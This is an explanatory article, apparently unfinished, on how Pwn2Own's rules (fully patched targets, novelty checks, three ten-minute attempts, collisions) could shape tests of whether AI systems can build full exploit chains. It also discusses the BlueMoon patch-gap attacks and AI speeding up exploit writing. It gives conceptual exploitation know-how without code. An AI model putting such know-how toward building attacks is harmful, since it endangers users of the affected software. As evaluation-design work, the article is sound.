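# Pwn2Own and other exploitation contests as models for testing whether AI can build full exploit chains

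## What a full exploit chain is and how Pwn2Own judges one

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs two or three times a year. ZDI is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys software flaws from researchers. For the contest, it sets up fully updated browsers, phones, servers and other products, and pays people who can take control of them through flaws that the manufacturers do not yet know about. The name combines "pwn", hackers' slang for taking over a machine, with "own", because whoever broke into the laptop in the original contest got to keep it. ZDI checks on the spot that each attack works, so the contest's rules can serve as a starting point for testing whether an AI system can build a complete attack on current software.

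### Why one flaw is rarely enough

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain control of a target. Writing an exploit can be much harder than finding a flaw, because many flaws will crash a browser but far fewer will let an outsider run their own code inside it.

Pwn2Own pays for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know of. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already known, usually with a published fix. An exploit developer can study that fix to see where the flaw was, but the finished exploit fails on any machine that has the fix installed. A zero-day exploit works on up-to-date machines, and its author had no fix to learn from.

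A full chain is an exploit that combines several vulnerabilities to get past every barrier in its way. Modern browsers are designed to limit the damage when a hostile web page exploits a flaw. They handle web pages in a restricted process called the renderer, and a set of limits called the sandbox controls what the renderer may touch. An attacker whose page takes over the renderer still cannot read the user's files. There are two ways out. A sandbox escape usually exploits a flaw in the more trusted parts of the browser. A kernel privilege escalation exploits a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system that governs every program on the machine, and gives the attacker the highest rights on it.

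Even the first step of a chain can require more than one flaw. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the Berlin contest of May 2026 require an entry to defeat the target's built-in defences, including Address Space Layout Randomization, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory. So an attacker often needs one flaw to leak an address before they can exploit another that corrupts memory.

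*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Orange Tsai of the security firm DEVCORE chained four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. All four were logic bugs, meaning that the program ran as written, but its developers had written the wrong instructions. Phones have similar layers of defense. In October 2026, the Japanese company Ikotas Labs used four flaws to run its own code on a Samsung Galaxy S26 by sending it one email, according to Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026). Samsung already knew about one of the flaws. Ikotas's chief executive said he had a further chain for gaining higher privileges on the phone.

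The number of flaws is a poor guide to how serious an attack is. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*, a French news report on the October contest, points out that the rights an attacker gains and the conditions the attack needs count as well. Many winning entries use a single flaw, because the product has only one real barrier or because one flaw gets past all of them. On the first day in Berlin, one bug was enough to exploit OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and another was enough to exploit Nvidia's Container Toolkit.

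A win at Pwn2Own doesn't necessarily require a full chain. The schedule Childs published for Berlin lists 49 entries, six of which targeted browsers. Five of those six were "renderer only", meaning the contestants planned to compromise the browser's renderer process without escaping its sandbox. Orange Tsai's was the only browser entry that aimed to escape the sandbox. Someone who hears that an AI system "won at Pwn2Own" would need to know which kind of entry it was to tell whether the system had built a full chain.

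### From one laptop to 31 targets

Dragos Ruiu, founder of the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, started the contest in 2007 to disprove the common belief that Apple's Mac OS X was far more secure than its competitors. According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, the organiser's own history, he at first offered only the laptops as prizes. On the first day of the conference he asked ZDI to take part, and ZDI offered a flat $10,000 for any vulnerability a contestant used. Dino Dai Zovi won with a flaw in Apple's QuickTime media software, which he found and exploited in a single night.

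ZDI is two years older than the contest. The network-equipment company 3Com set it up in 2005 to pay researchers for zero-days (Gorenc, 2020, *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*). 3Com sold a product that filtered attacks out of network traffic, and early knowledge of a flaw let it protect its customers while the vendor was still writing a fix. Hewlett-Packard bought 3Com, and Trend Micro acquired the programme in 2015. The business reason has stayed the same under all three owners, and it explains much of the rules, because ZDI is buying flaws and wants new ones with full documentation.

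Pwn2Own's targets have followed the market. The contest added more browsers and operating systems in 2008 and 2009, and had its first successful attack on a phone, an iPhone 3GS, in 2010. In 2015 the organisers made the browser category much harder by requiring contestants to beat extra Windows defences previously reserved for a special grand prize. They added virtual machines in 2016, a Tesla in 2019, industrial control systems in 2020 and a separate category for AI software in 2025. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 31 targets in ten categories, with AI products in four of them, and still calls browsers the "traditional" target.

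Two editions took place in 2026 after that announcement. Berlin, from 14 to 16 May, concentrated on business software, and ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days, by Childs's final count. Ireland, from 6 to 8 October in Cork, had phones, printers, smart-home devices and wearables alongside AI tools. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, gives its total as $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days. (TrendAI is the name of Trend Micro's business-security arm.)

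The Ireland contest paid nearly the same amount for twice as many flaws, but the difference is hard to interpret. The totals count individual flaws, so a chain of five counts five times as much as a chain of one. The products also differed, and researchers choose what to attack. As KultureGeek notes, a product missing from the list of successes has not necessarily withstood a comparable set of attacks.

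### One entry against Microsoft Edge

Suppose two researchers have built an exploit that starts from a web page and ends outside Edge's sandbox, and they want to enter it under the Berlin rules.

The contestants write to ZDI, open researcher accounts and fill in a questionnaire and a form for the target, all by 7 May, a week before the contest. They must say which Edge challenge they are attempting: renderer only, sandbox escape or kernel privilege escalation. ZDI tells them the exact software versions and settings. They have done most of the work by this point, and the rules don't limit how long it can take. If Microsoft then releases an update that fixes one of the flaws they exploit, they must repair the chain or withdraw.

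The day before the contest, ZDI randomly draws the order of attempts. The order matters when several contestants pick the same target, because the first to succeed wins the full prize and later ones get less money. The points that decide the overall winner do not shrink in the same way, so a team with an unlucky draw can still win the title.

For the demonstration, ZDI's staff install Edge in its default configuration on a fully updated copy of Windows 11. *Behind the Scenes of Pwn2Own Toronto 2022* (Gorenc, 2022) describes how an analyst asks whether the contestants are ready and then the countdown begins. Edge opens a page from a server on the team's laptop, and the exploit must do the rest without anyone clicking on a dialog box or restarting the machine. It passes if it runs the team's instructions outside the sandbox and fetches information, chosen by ZDI, that the sandbox normally protects.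 The team gets up to three tries, each with a fixed time limit, and may change the exploit between them. ZDI hides the screens from spectators to keep the unpatched flaws secret. Of the 22 entries on Berlin's first day, 13 succeeded outright, three worked but relied on flaws that were already known, three did not work in the time allowed, and contestants withdrew the other three.

Immediately afterward, away from the stage, the researchers give ZDI the working exploit and a paper that covers every vulnerability in the chain, the order in which the exploit uses them and the techniques involved. The paper also includes the faulty code with their comments. Without the paper, the entry does not count. ZDI's analysts check whether they already know any of the flaws, and then Microsoft's people hear the details and ask their own questions. Gorenc says a popular one is "How did you find this?" The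 rules have a long list of what the paper must contain, but it doesn't include how the team found the flaws, how long it took or what tools it used. After the handover, vendors have 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026).

ZDI pays winners within eight weeks of their meeting all these requirements. It may pay less than the advertised sum if part of the chain breaks a rule, particularly if the entry is a collision, meaning that it uses a vulnerability already known to the vendor, the organiser or an earlier contestant. Orange Tsai's Edge entry had no such problems and earned the full $175,000.

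### What a test of an AI system needs

A capability test should let testers compare AI systems, or decide whether a system has reached a level at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. Testers need a defined task, a pass mark, a development budget, repeated runs and a record of human help, because one impressive exploit is not enough for either purpose.

The task has to specify the product, its version and settings, where the attacker starts, and where the attack must end. "Break into a browser" could mean compromising only the renderer or getting all the way to the kernel, which are very different achievements. The task also has to specify what information the AI system starts with. A system that is given a description of an n-day doesn't have to search for a flaw, and that search may be most of the work.

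The criteria for success should be set before the test starts, and someone other than the developer should be able to check whether they were met. Without criteria set in advance, people can easily mistake a crash, or a plausible description of how an attack might work, for success.

A development budget is the time, computing power and human help allowed for building an exploit before anyone demonstrates it. Dai Zovi's 2007 win is unusual because his development time is on record. For most contest entries, the public learns that the exploit ran in a few minutes on stage, but not whether it took a week or a year to build. This missing information matters more with AI systems because a developer can run many copies at once, and a result from one copy over an afternoon is weak evidence of what a thousand copies could do in a month.

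AI systems behave differently from run to run, so a test needs repeated runs, each doing the whole job from a fresh start. If a system succeeds in its only run, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 2.5% to 100%. If it fails ten runs out of ten, the interval still extends up to about 31%. Launching a finished exploit ten times shows how reliable that exploit is, but not whether the system could produce another.

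The record of human help is probably the easiest of the five to neglect. In an AI-assisted entry, people choose the targets and direct the work, and AI systems do part of it. In an AI-built entry, an AI system finds the vulnerabilities and writes the exploit, and people only set it up and submit the result. Both can produce the same program, so a judge who sees only the program cannot tell which kind of entry it is. A single hint from an expert, such as "look at how these two components share memory", may also have decided the outcome.

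Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own 2017*, a look back at that year's contest, describes the event as "an annual assessment of the state of security". By that description, the contest assesses the vendors' software. A test of an AI system assesses the attacker, but ZDI wrote its rules for a different purpose. How many of such a test's five requirements do the contest rules meet?

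## Fully patched targets and the check that a vulnerability is new

The contest rules are most useful for defining the task and setting the pass mark. ZDI publishes in advance which software contestants will face and which flaws count, and a tester could copy much of the wording. ZDI also has a routine for checking that an exploit works and that its flaws are new, though it keeps a lot of freedom to depart from it.

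### The software contestants face

For its 2026 Berlin and Ireland contests, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) promised that targets would run in their default configuration on the latest, fully patched version of the operating system. For Berlin, it specified Windows 11 25H2, Windows Server 2025, Apple's macOS Tahoe and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1. The promise of the latest version covers only operating systems. Contestants learn the exact version of the browser or other application when they register, so a tester who borrows the rule should also specify the application's version.

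Researchers often publish a working exploit after the vendor releases a fix. An AI system tested on last year's browser could therefore build a chain largely from other people's code, which no longer works against the current browser.

Default settings keep the tester from making the target too easy. Turning off the sandbox would remove a stage of a browser chain, and the AI developer could still truthfully report "code execution in Chrome". At Pwn2Own the protections stay on, and the exploit has to defeat them. Besides address randomization and the sandbox, they include Data Execution Prevention, which stops the processor from running data as if it were instructions. Microsoft Office opens files in Protected View and Adobe Reader runs in Protected Mode, which both limit what a malicious document can do. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on a user's computer, keep their sandboxes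 on, and nobody may start them in a mode that skips permission prompts.

For the Ireland contest, Zero Day Initiative added that devices must be fully set up and running when the attempt begins. This excludes attacks that only work before the owner has paired the device with a phone.

Many companies tighten the default settings on their staff's machines, so a success against default Windows is weak evidence about a bank's locked-down laptops. ZDI may also allow non-default settings if it considers them normal use, and in Berlin it excluded some components, such as 3D acceleration in virtual machines. A tester should publish the full list of settings, because "default" can be interpreted in different ways.

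In Berlin, the Windows browsers ran inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. Testers can save a virtual machine's state and restore it before every run, so each copy of an AI system starts against exactly the same target. Safari ran on a real MacBook, and the contest in Ireland used real phones. Real devices are slower to reset.

### Which flaws count as new

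The rules for both contests require vulnerabilities to be "unknown, unpublished, and/or not previously reported" to the vendor or ZDI. The "and/or" is careless because, read literally, it would allow a flaw that someone had described on a blog, as long as nobody had reported it. ZDI obviously doesn't intend that, but an AI test should use "and".

The requirement that a vulnerability be new is probably the most valuable thing an AI test can take from the contest. Language models learn from public text and code, including security advisories and published exploits. If a system exploits a flaw that someone has already written up, testers can't easily tell whether it worked out the attack or remembered it. It can't remember a flaw that nobody has written about, though it can remember similar flaws and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Human researchers do that too, so it seems fair to count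 it as skill.

Several narrower rules stop contestants from getting around these conditions. Contestants may use each vulnerability only once across all categories. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge share most of their code, so without this rule an AI system could find one flaw and score twice. The first flaw in a chain must be in the registered product, and so must the sandbox escape, unless the chain goes through the kernel. In Ireland, every flaw also had to be in the software version ZDI had installed. That seems to prevent an attacker from bringing in an old component with a known weakness and exploiting that instead.

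ZDI also treats known side-channel attacks on processors as known vulnerabilities. A side channel lets a program work out secret information indirectly, for example from how long the processor takes to do something, and attackers can use one to learn where a program is in memory. Some of these weaknesses are in the hardware, so even a fully patched target can still have publicly known flaws.

### When the fix is public but users don't have it

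The same thing happens on a larger scale in ordinary software. Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project. Chromium's developers may fix a flaw in the public code weeks before the fix reaches users of the stable version of Chrome. Researchers call this delay the patch gap. During the gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw, and attack browsers that have every available update.

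Spies did this in the summer of 2026. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026), written for the security company Volexity, describes three Chinese groups that used the same chain of two Chrome flaws and one Windows flaw. The third group used it on 3 and 4 September, luring people to fake copies of real websites. Another security company, Proofpoint, had been tracking the chain under the name BlueMoon and counted four espionage groups using it, but could not link all of them to China.

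Someone reported one of the Chrome flaws to the Chromium project on 4 August, according to ilsoftware.it's *BlueMoon* (2026). Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) dates the fix in Chromium's public code to 7 August, the first known attack to 28 August, and the fix in stable Chrome to 3 September. The flaw therefore stayed open in stable Chrome for 27 days after the fix became public. Proofpoint thinks whoever built the chain probably worked from Chromium's public fixes. If so, they needed at most three weeks to build the part that attacks this flaw. The Windows part was older, since its program file is dated 2025.

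BlueMoon would have had trouble at Pwn2Own for two different reasons, as the table shows.

| Part of the BlueMoon chain | Did it work on the latest release in late August? | Was the flaw still unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Yes, on stable Chrome | No, Chromium's public code already had the fixes |
| One flaw in the Windows kernel | No, only on older versions of Windows | Yes |

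The Chrome flaws worked against a fully patched browser but were not new. The Windows flaw was a true zero-day, but it failed the condition about patches. Proofpoint found it only in older versions of Windows, the newest being the original 2021 release of Windows 11, while the Berlin targets ran 25H2. If a test required only "the latest stable Chrome", the browser half of BlueMoon would have passed even though its makers had not discovered the flaws. The Windows half would have passed a test that required only "previously unknown flaws", even though it worked on machines that most users should have replaced or upgraded.

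This distinction has become more important with AI. Mark Kelly, a researcher at Proofpoint, said in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) that a four-week gap used to be reasonable because attackers rarely turned a fix into an exploit that fast. He said people were now doing this with AI, and that AI is "pretty good at it" because the code is open. Proofpoint also saw inconclusive signs that AI had helped build BlueMoon. Google began moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle on 8 September, partly to get fixes to users sooner. This should shorten the gap but won't eliminate it.

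Building an exploit from a public fix is a different skill from finding the flaw, because the fix shows which lines are faulty and leaves the attacker much less to search. A test should keep these results, since people with fully updated browsers were among BlueMoon's intended victims, but it should score them separately. To do that, testers need to check each flaw in a chain against the public source code as it stood while the AI system was working. Release notes are not enough, because Google withholds the details of a bug until most users have the fix, and by then the corrected code may have been public for weeks.

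Even "the latest version" can be ambiguous on a given day. Cash and Lancaster write that the flaws were still unpatched during the attacks of 3 and 4 September, but Proofpoint reports that one of the fixes reached stable Chrome on 3 September. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the chain had other flaws and Chrome updates reach users gradually. Google announced in *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) that Chrome 153 would roll out over "days/weeks", so two people who each have the newest Chrome available to them can be running different code. A tester should record the full build number, which for that release on Linux was 153.0.8010.36.

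### From the demonstration to the vendor's fix

ZDI's staff judge the demonstration on the spot. In Berlin, except in renderer-only entries, the contestant's code had to end up running with elevated privileges, which on Windows meant at least "Medium integrity". Windows gives each running program an integrity level that limits what it can change. Ordinary programs run at Medium, and a browser's renderer runs below that. A judge can read the level off the machine.

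ZDI tells contestants before the contest what protected information the exploit will have to retrieve, which makes it much harder to pass off a staged window or a harmless crash as a successful attack. The Ireland rules let an entry qualify either by running code or by retrieving such information, so a success there didn't always mean that the attacker could run arbitrary code. An AI test should require one or the other for each target. It could also go further than ZDI by placing a random string on the target just before each run. An exploit that returns the right string must have reached it, so the result wouldn't depend on the AI system's own account of the attack.

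After the demonstration, contestants must hand over a written report detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the attack, along with a recording of the network traffic where relevant. The report must give the target's version, the steps for running the exploit, and any preconditions that affect whether it works. It must also assign each flaw to a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software mistake. ZDI requires the faulty code as text with line numbers and does not accept screenshots of it.

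Most of this would be just as useful in an AI test. Preconditions matter especially, because an exploit that works only when a certain file is open is a lesser achievement than one that works on any machine. Requiring a description of every flaw and the order in which the exploit uses them also lets a judge check whether the result is really a chain, which a video or summary alone would not allow.

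ZDI and the vendor then decide whether the flaws are new by each checking its own records. ZDI's records cover flaws it has bought from researchers and flaws that earlier contestants have used, while the vendor's cover flaws that its staff have found or outsiders have reported. Neither set of records is public, so nobody else can repeat the check. A flaw that a government or a private seller of exploits has kept secret will also pass as new.

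Finally, the flaws go to the vendor for repair, and the exploit and report become ZDI's property. The contest rules set no deadline for the repair. The 90 days that vendors get, which Infosecurity Magazine reported from Berlin, are a separate commitment by ZDI. Counted from the last day of each contest, that period ended on 14 August 2026 for Berlin and will end in early January 2027 for Ireland. Until a vendor publishes its fix, outsiders mostly have to rely on ZDI's account of what a winning entry did. A public claim about an AI-built chain would probably face a similar wait, so a tester should plan for an independent expert to examine the exploit in confidence during that time.

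ZDI makes the final decision at nearly every stage, and contestants agree to this beforehand. It alone determines what counts as a successful entry. It can extend a contestant's time, for example after a network failure. It decides whether part of a chain is a known vulnerability or just a technique for exploiting one. It can accept, for less money, an attack that relies on forcing the target back to an older version of its software, which would otherwise be a way around the patching rule. In Ireland the rules listed web pages in the default browser and four kinds of radio connection as the remote routes into a phone. They didn't mention email, so ZDI had to judge whether an attack that starts with an email, like the one from Ikotas Labs, belonged in the category.

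This freedom suits a contest because ZDI is buying flaws, and it would be silly to reject a valuable one just because the rules didn't cover it. In a capability test, the same freedom would let a judge change the pass mark after seeing the result. The judge could face considerable pressure to do so if the AI's developer is paying for the test, or if a pass would oblige the developer to delay a product. So the testers should write down how they will decide awkward cases before the first run. They could also let someone independent of both the testers and the developer decide any case they failed to foresee.

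### Collisions and reduced awards

The Ikotas entry against the Galaxy S26 was also a collision, because Samsung already knew about one of its four flaws. The full prize for a remote attack on that phone was $50,000. ZDI may reject an entry that includes a known flaw or accept it for a smaller sum. The rules contain no formula for the reduction, so one known flaw out of four doesn't automatically reduce the prize by a quarter.

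A collision makes a flaw less valuable to ZDI, which doesn't want to buy the same flaw twice, but whoever found it may be just as skilled. Vendors can know about a flaw for months while it remains in their latest release. For example, Google's (2026) August list of security fixes for Chrome 152 includes a critical flaw that an outside researcher had reported on 27 March. If an AI system had found the same flaw on its own in May and exploited it on a fully updated copy of Chrome, ZDI would have recorded a collision. Yet the system could not have looked the flaw up unless the report or the fix was already public.

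Evaluators testing an AI therefore need to find out who already knew about the flaw and where they had recorded it. If the flaw had been publicly described or fixed in public source code, the system might have copied the discovery. If the only record was in the vendor's private files, the collision is no reason to doubt that the system found the flaw, and a capability test should count it as a success even though ZDI would pay less for it.

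A flaw involved in a collision was probably one of the easier ones to find, since several people found it independently. On Berlin's first day, three of the 16 working entries relied on known flaws. That share may grow. *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (Security Point Break, 2026) reports that submissions to ZDI rose 450% in a year, which ZDI's Dustin Childs attributed to researchers using AI tools. Each real flaw reported is one more that a later finder can collide with, so an AI system whose ability stayed the same could score lower on novelty every year.

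### A target that changes until the last day

When targets must be fully patched, a late fix can invalidate contestants' entries, as reportedly happened at the Berlin contest. A researcher who goes by ggwhyp had built a full chain against Firefox on Windows, but ZDI refused the entry because it had more applicants than places. ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed them in version 150.0.3 in the week of the contest. Childs told Security Point Break that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries from the competition". Mozilla confirmed the report and the fix to the same site, but Childs is the only source for the effect on other contestants.

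Those contestants may have found the same flaw as ggwhyp, or the fix may have changed something else their exploits needed. Either way, the update did not make them less skilled. If an AI system had built one of the lost entries, a test that recorded only the result on the day would have marked it as a failure.

Fixes released before the contest are more likely to break long chains than short ones. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of being fixed between the day a team finishes its exploit and the day of the contest, and that the fixes are independent. An exploit with one flaw then has a 90% chance of surviving, while a chain of four has a 0.9⁴ chance, or about 66%. The 10% is only an illustration, and a team with spare flaws can repair its chain. Still, requiring the newest software on a fixed date makes the ability to build full chains look rarer than it is.

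Using fully patched targets also makes results from different months hard to compare. Chrome 152 contained 327 security fixes, and Chrome 153, a month later, contained another 230. If one AI system breaks Chrome 152 and a newer system fails against Chrome 153, the newer system may be weaker, or the update may have removed the flaws it would have found. Testers can avoid this problem by running both systems against the same build in the same week, if the older system is still available.

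Testers could instead freeze one version of Chrome and use it for years. Every later system would then face the same target, but vendors would publish fixes for its flaws, researchers would write about them, and newer AI systems would learn from both. Cutting off internet access would stop a system from looking up the flaws during the test, but not from remembering what it had read about them in training. No contest rule can keep the target the same for years and also keep its flaws unknown.

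### Where the exploit came from

ZDI's procedure does not establish who or what did the work. The retrieved information proves the exploit ran, and the check against existing records makes it likely that the flaws were new. A company could still give its AI system a zero-day that its staff had found, let the system write the last piece of code, and pass every check. Even a careful written report is poor evidence of human understanding, since Childs says researchers already use AI to write the documents they need to register. To credit an AI system with a chain, a judge would need records from the weeks before the demonstration.

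## What the ten-minute attempt window measures

Pwn2Own's only time limit applies to the demonstration, not to the weeks of work before it. The demonstration tests whether a finished exploit is reliable and runs by itself.

### Three tries in half an hour

Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for Pwn2Own Berlin, a contestant gets up to three attempts of ten minutes each. Every step of the attack must finish within a single attempt, and all three attempts must fit into thirty minutes, not counting device setup time.

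Once an attempt has begun, the contestant may not touch the exploit except to show the judges that their code is running. Depending on the type of attempt, the attack must either need no interaction beyond the action that launches it or be fully automated and start from one command. ZDI's example of a violation is a contestant who copies a password from the output of the first stage and pastes it into the command for the second. Doing that would take a real attacker only a few seconds, but at Pwn2Own the attempt fails. The rules do allow several interactions in attempts against coding agents, presumably because people normally use these programs by typing requests and answering prompts.

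Contestants may repair the exploit between attempts, but repairs use up attempt time. Someone who uses the full ten minutes and then spends ten more on a repair has time for only one more try. Contestants who registered for a bonus can also drop it during the attempt and still win the basic prize.

The ten-minute limit rules out slow attacks. An exploit that has to guess a memory address, and usually needs an hour to guess right, would fail on stage, though it could work against a server that runs day and night. The limit probably reflects the schedule of a three-day event more than how attackers behave.

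### How reliable is an exploit that passes?

Exploits often fail for reasons outside their author's control. A program may arrange its memory differently each time it starts. Some flaws are race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, so the exploit has to get the timing right. An IBM researcher known as chompie used a race condition against Red Hat Enterprise Linux in Berlin.

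Three attempts give an unreliable exploit a fairly good chance of passing. If an exploit works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will work at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. An exploit that works 20% of the time passes 49% of the time, and one that works half the time passes 87.5% of the time.

A long exploit chain is more likely to fail under the three-attempt limit than a short one, because every stage has to work in the same attempt. If a chain has four stages and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole chain works in 41% of attempts and has a 79% chance of working at least once in three attempts. An exploit with only one such stage would have a more than 99% chance.

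A success on stage is weak evidence that an exploit is reliable. If an exploit works on its first and only launch, the one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is only 5%, because an exploit with a *p* of 5% would succeed on one launch in twenty. (The range of 2.5% to 100% given earlier for a single successful run is two-sided, so it starts lower.) ZDI's daily results don't report how many attempts each winner needed. If we know only that one of up to three attempts worked, the lower bound falls to 1.7%. After three failures, the upper bound on *p* is 63%, so even an exploit that works more often than not could fail all three times.

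Testers can get a much higher lower bound on *p* by launching the exploit more often and restoring the target to the same state each time. If the exploit works 29 times out of 29, the bound rises to 90%. Even at ten minutes per launch, that takes less than five hours.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but at Pwn2Own they often won't be, partly because contestants can repair their exploits. Suppose an exploit works 20% of the time. After a first failure, the contestant skips the second attempt in order to fix the exploit, which then works 80% of the time on the third. The chance of passing is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%, compared with 49% for three tries without a repair.

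Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. For example, an exploit written for a slightly different version of the software may fail every time. If half of all entries always worked and half never did, 50% of attempts would still work, but only 50% of entries would pass, instead of the 87.5% expected from three independent attempts.

In an AI test, a person who fixes the exploit between attempts has helped to build it, and an AI system that fixes it has had extra development time. The simplest solution is to forbid changes to the exploit after the first launch.

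### The months before the demonstration

ZDI announced the Berlin contest in March 2026, apparently on the 11th, and closed registration 57 days later, on 7 May. That period is more than 2,700 times as long as the thirty minutes on stage. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) announced the targets for the autumn contest on 21 July, 77 days before the first attempt.

Neither figure limits how long contestants can spend developing an exploit. They may have started long before the announcement, and many products return from one contest to the next. The Sonos Era 300, a smart speaker, was a target in Ireland in both 2025 and 2026, so anyone planning to attack it in 2026 could have begun a year earlier. Trend Micro (2025) reported that a researcher from STAR Labs exploited the speaker with a single bug in 2025. In 2026, Jack Dates of RET2 Systems broke into it with a chain that ran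 in less than a minute, according to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato altre tre volte al Pwn2Own Ireland* (2026).

Even if we knew when work on an entry began, we wouldn't know how much work went into it, because teams differ in size. Compass Security's entry against OpenAI's Codex in Berlin listed five people, while other contestants entered alone.

### How the attempts went in 2026

Childs published a result for every Berlin entry at the end of each day. The table totals those results and counts collisions as successes because the exploits worked on stage.

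| Day in Berlin | Entries | Worked | Ran out of time | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 22 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 May | 18 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 May | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Contestants attempted 44 entries, and 36 of them (82%) worked. The Russian news site OpenNET attributed all the failures to the time limit. It reported seven, but its own list correctly names eight failed targets. Childs says of all eight, in nearly the same words, that the contestants could not get their exploit working "within the time allotted". That phrase covers both an exploit that crashed three times and one that needed another minute, so it explains little about why an attempt failed.

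For Ireland, Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026), a Czech press report, gives 51 successes against 63 "targets", or 81%. These must be attempts, since the report lists seven against a single phone. As a press figure, it is less certain than the one for Berlin. The organiser's schedule, also titled *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), gives "more than 60 entries" on the day before the contest. That is consistent with 63 attempts, but at least one contestant later withdrew an entry. If the 63 includes withdrawals, the comparable figure for Berlin is 36 out of 49, or 73%.

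Results also vary a good deal from one contest day to another. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) reported 17 attempts on the first day of that contest, with no failures. The first day in Ireland in 2026 had at least two failures, one against a Brother printer, according to *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026), and one against Google's Pixel 10 phone.

It would be a mistake to use 80% as the human score for an AI system to beat, because contestants choose their own targets and normally register only once they have something that might work. People who searched for months and found nothing don't appear in the count. For example, nobody entered against the iPhone 17 in Ireland, so the count includes no failed attempts on it. The count also omits some finished exploits, because Berlin ran out of places for the first time in the contest's history, as Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin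 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports.

The totals also can't be used to tell how reliable the exploits were. If every exploit in Berlin had worked on 43% of launches, and attempts were independent, about 82% of the exploits would have passed. The total would be the same if 82% of the exploits worked every time and the rest never did.

### Why running out of time doesn't mean there was no exploit

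A failed attempt is poor evidence that the target was secure. Of the eight targets that survived an attempt in Berlin in May, five were exploited by other contestants at the same event. Childs reports that Giuseppe Calì ran out of time against VMware's ESXi, software for running virtual machines, the same day Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs exploited it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a team from VinSOC exploited a sixth target, Oracle's Autonomous AI Database, with five zero-days in October.

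The other two were Safari and Firefox. All five of Berlin's renderer-only browser entries targeted one or the other, and none succeeded. Two ran out of time, and the contestants withdrew three. But Mozilla had fixed ggwhyp's full Firefox chain that week, so at least one Firefox exploit had existed until very recently.

Contestants who failed may well have had a working exploit, and other people's successes don't tell us whether they did. An exploit that works on half of its launches will fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time, and one that works perfectly on its author's machine can fail on ZDI's because of a small difference in the setup. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato due volte al Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) reports that on the first day in Ireland, a team called White Noise Club could not get its Pixel 10 exploit working in time. Three other attempts on that phone succeeded,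 but whether White Noise Club's exploit had ever worked is not public.

The scoring rules may also increase the number of failed attempts. A contestant who withdraws after the contest has started loses half of the entry's points from their total, while one who tries and fails loses nothing. A contestant who doubts their exploit therefore has a reason to attempt it anyway.

Withdrawn entries are just as ambiguous. In 2025, Team Z3 withdrew a WhatsApp attack that was supposed to need no action from the victim. Trend Micro reported that the team still shared its research privately with ZDI and WhatsApp's owner, Meta.

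### An AI test needs two time limits

If testers started a ten-minute clock when the AI system first saw the target, the system would have to find the flaws, write the exploit and run it in the time that Pwn2Own contestants get just to run it. If testers timed only the demonstration, a developer could run thousands of copies of the system for half a year beforehand and then truthfully claim that its AI had broken into a phone in under a minute.

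An AI test therefore needs separate limits for developing an exploit and demonstrating it. The development limit covers everything from the AI system's first contact with the target to the finished exploit, and its size depends on what the testers want to learn. The attempt window starts after that. Ten minutes is a sensible default, with more time for targets that an attacker could work on for hours.

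Testers should record the result of each stage separately. If a system produces no exploit within its budget, it has failed at development. If it produces one that works on three launches out of twenty, it has found the flaws and built a chain, but not a reliable one. Three contest attempts with that exploit would probably all fail, and the result would look the same as a failure at development. A 15% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of victims, but one with a single well-guarded target may not get a second chance.

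The ban on interaction needs one change for an AI test. ZDI wrote it to stop people from steering the attack by hand, but an AI system running on the contestant's laptop could read the output of the first stage, choose the next step and fix mistakes. The attack would still start from one command and run without human input. Some future attacks may work this way, so this ability is worth testing, but it is different from writing an exploit that runs without help. To test whether a system can build a full chain, testers should save a copy of the exploit when the development budget runs out, disconnect the AI system, and launch only the saved copy.

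## Whether prize money measures difficulty

A good test of AI systems has tasks of graded difficulty, so that a weak system can pass some and a strong one can still fail some. Pwn2Own's prizes seem to provide such grades. In 2026, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) offered from $20,000 to $300,000, depending on the target. If the prizes track difficulty, a tester could report the largest one an AI system would have won.

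### The price list

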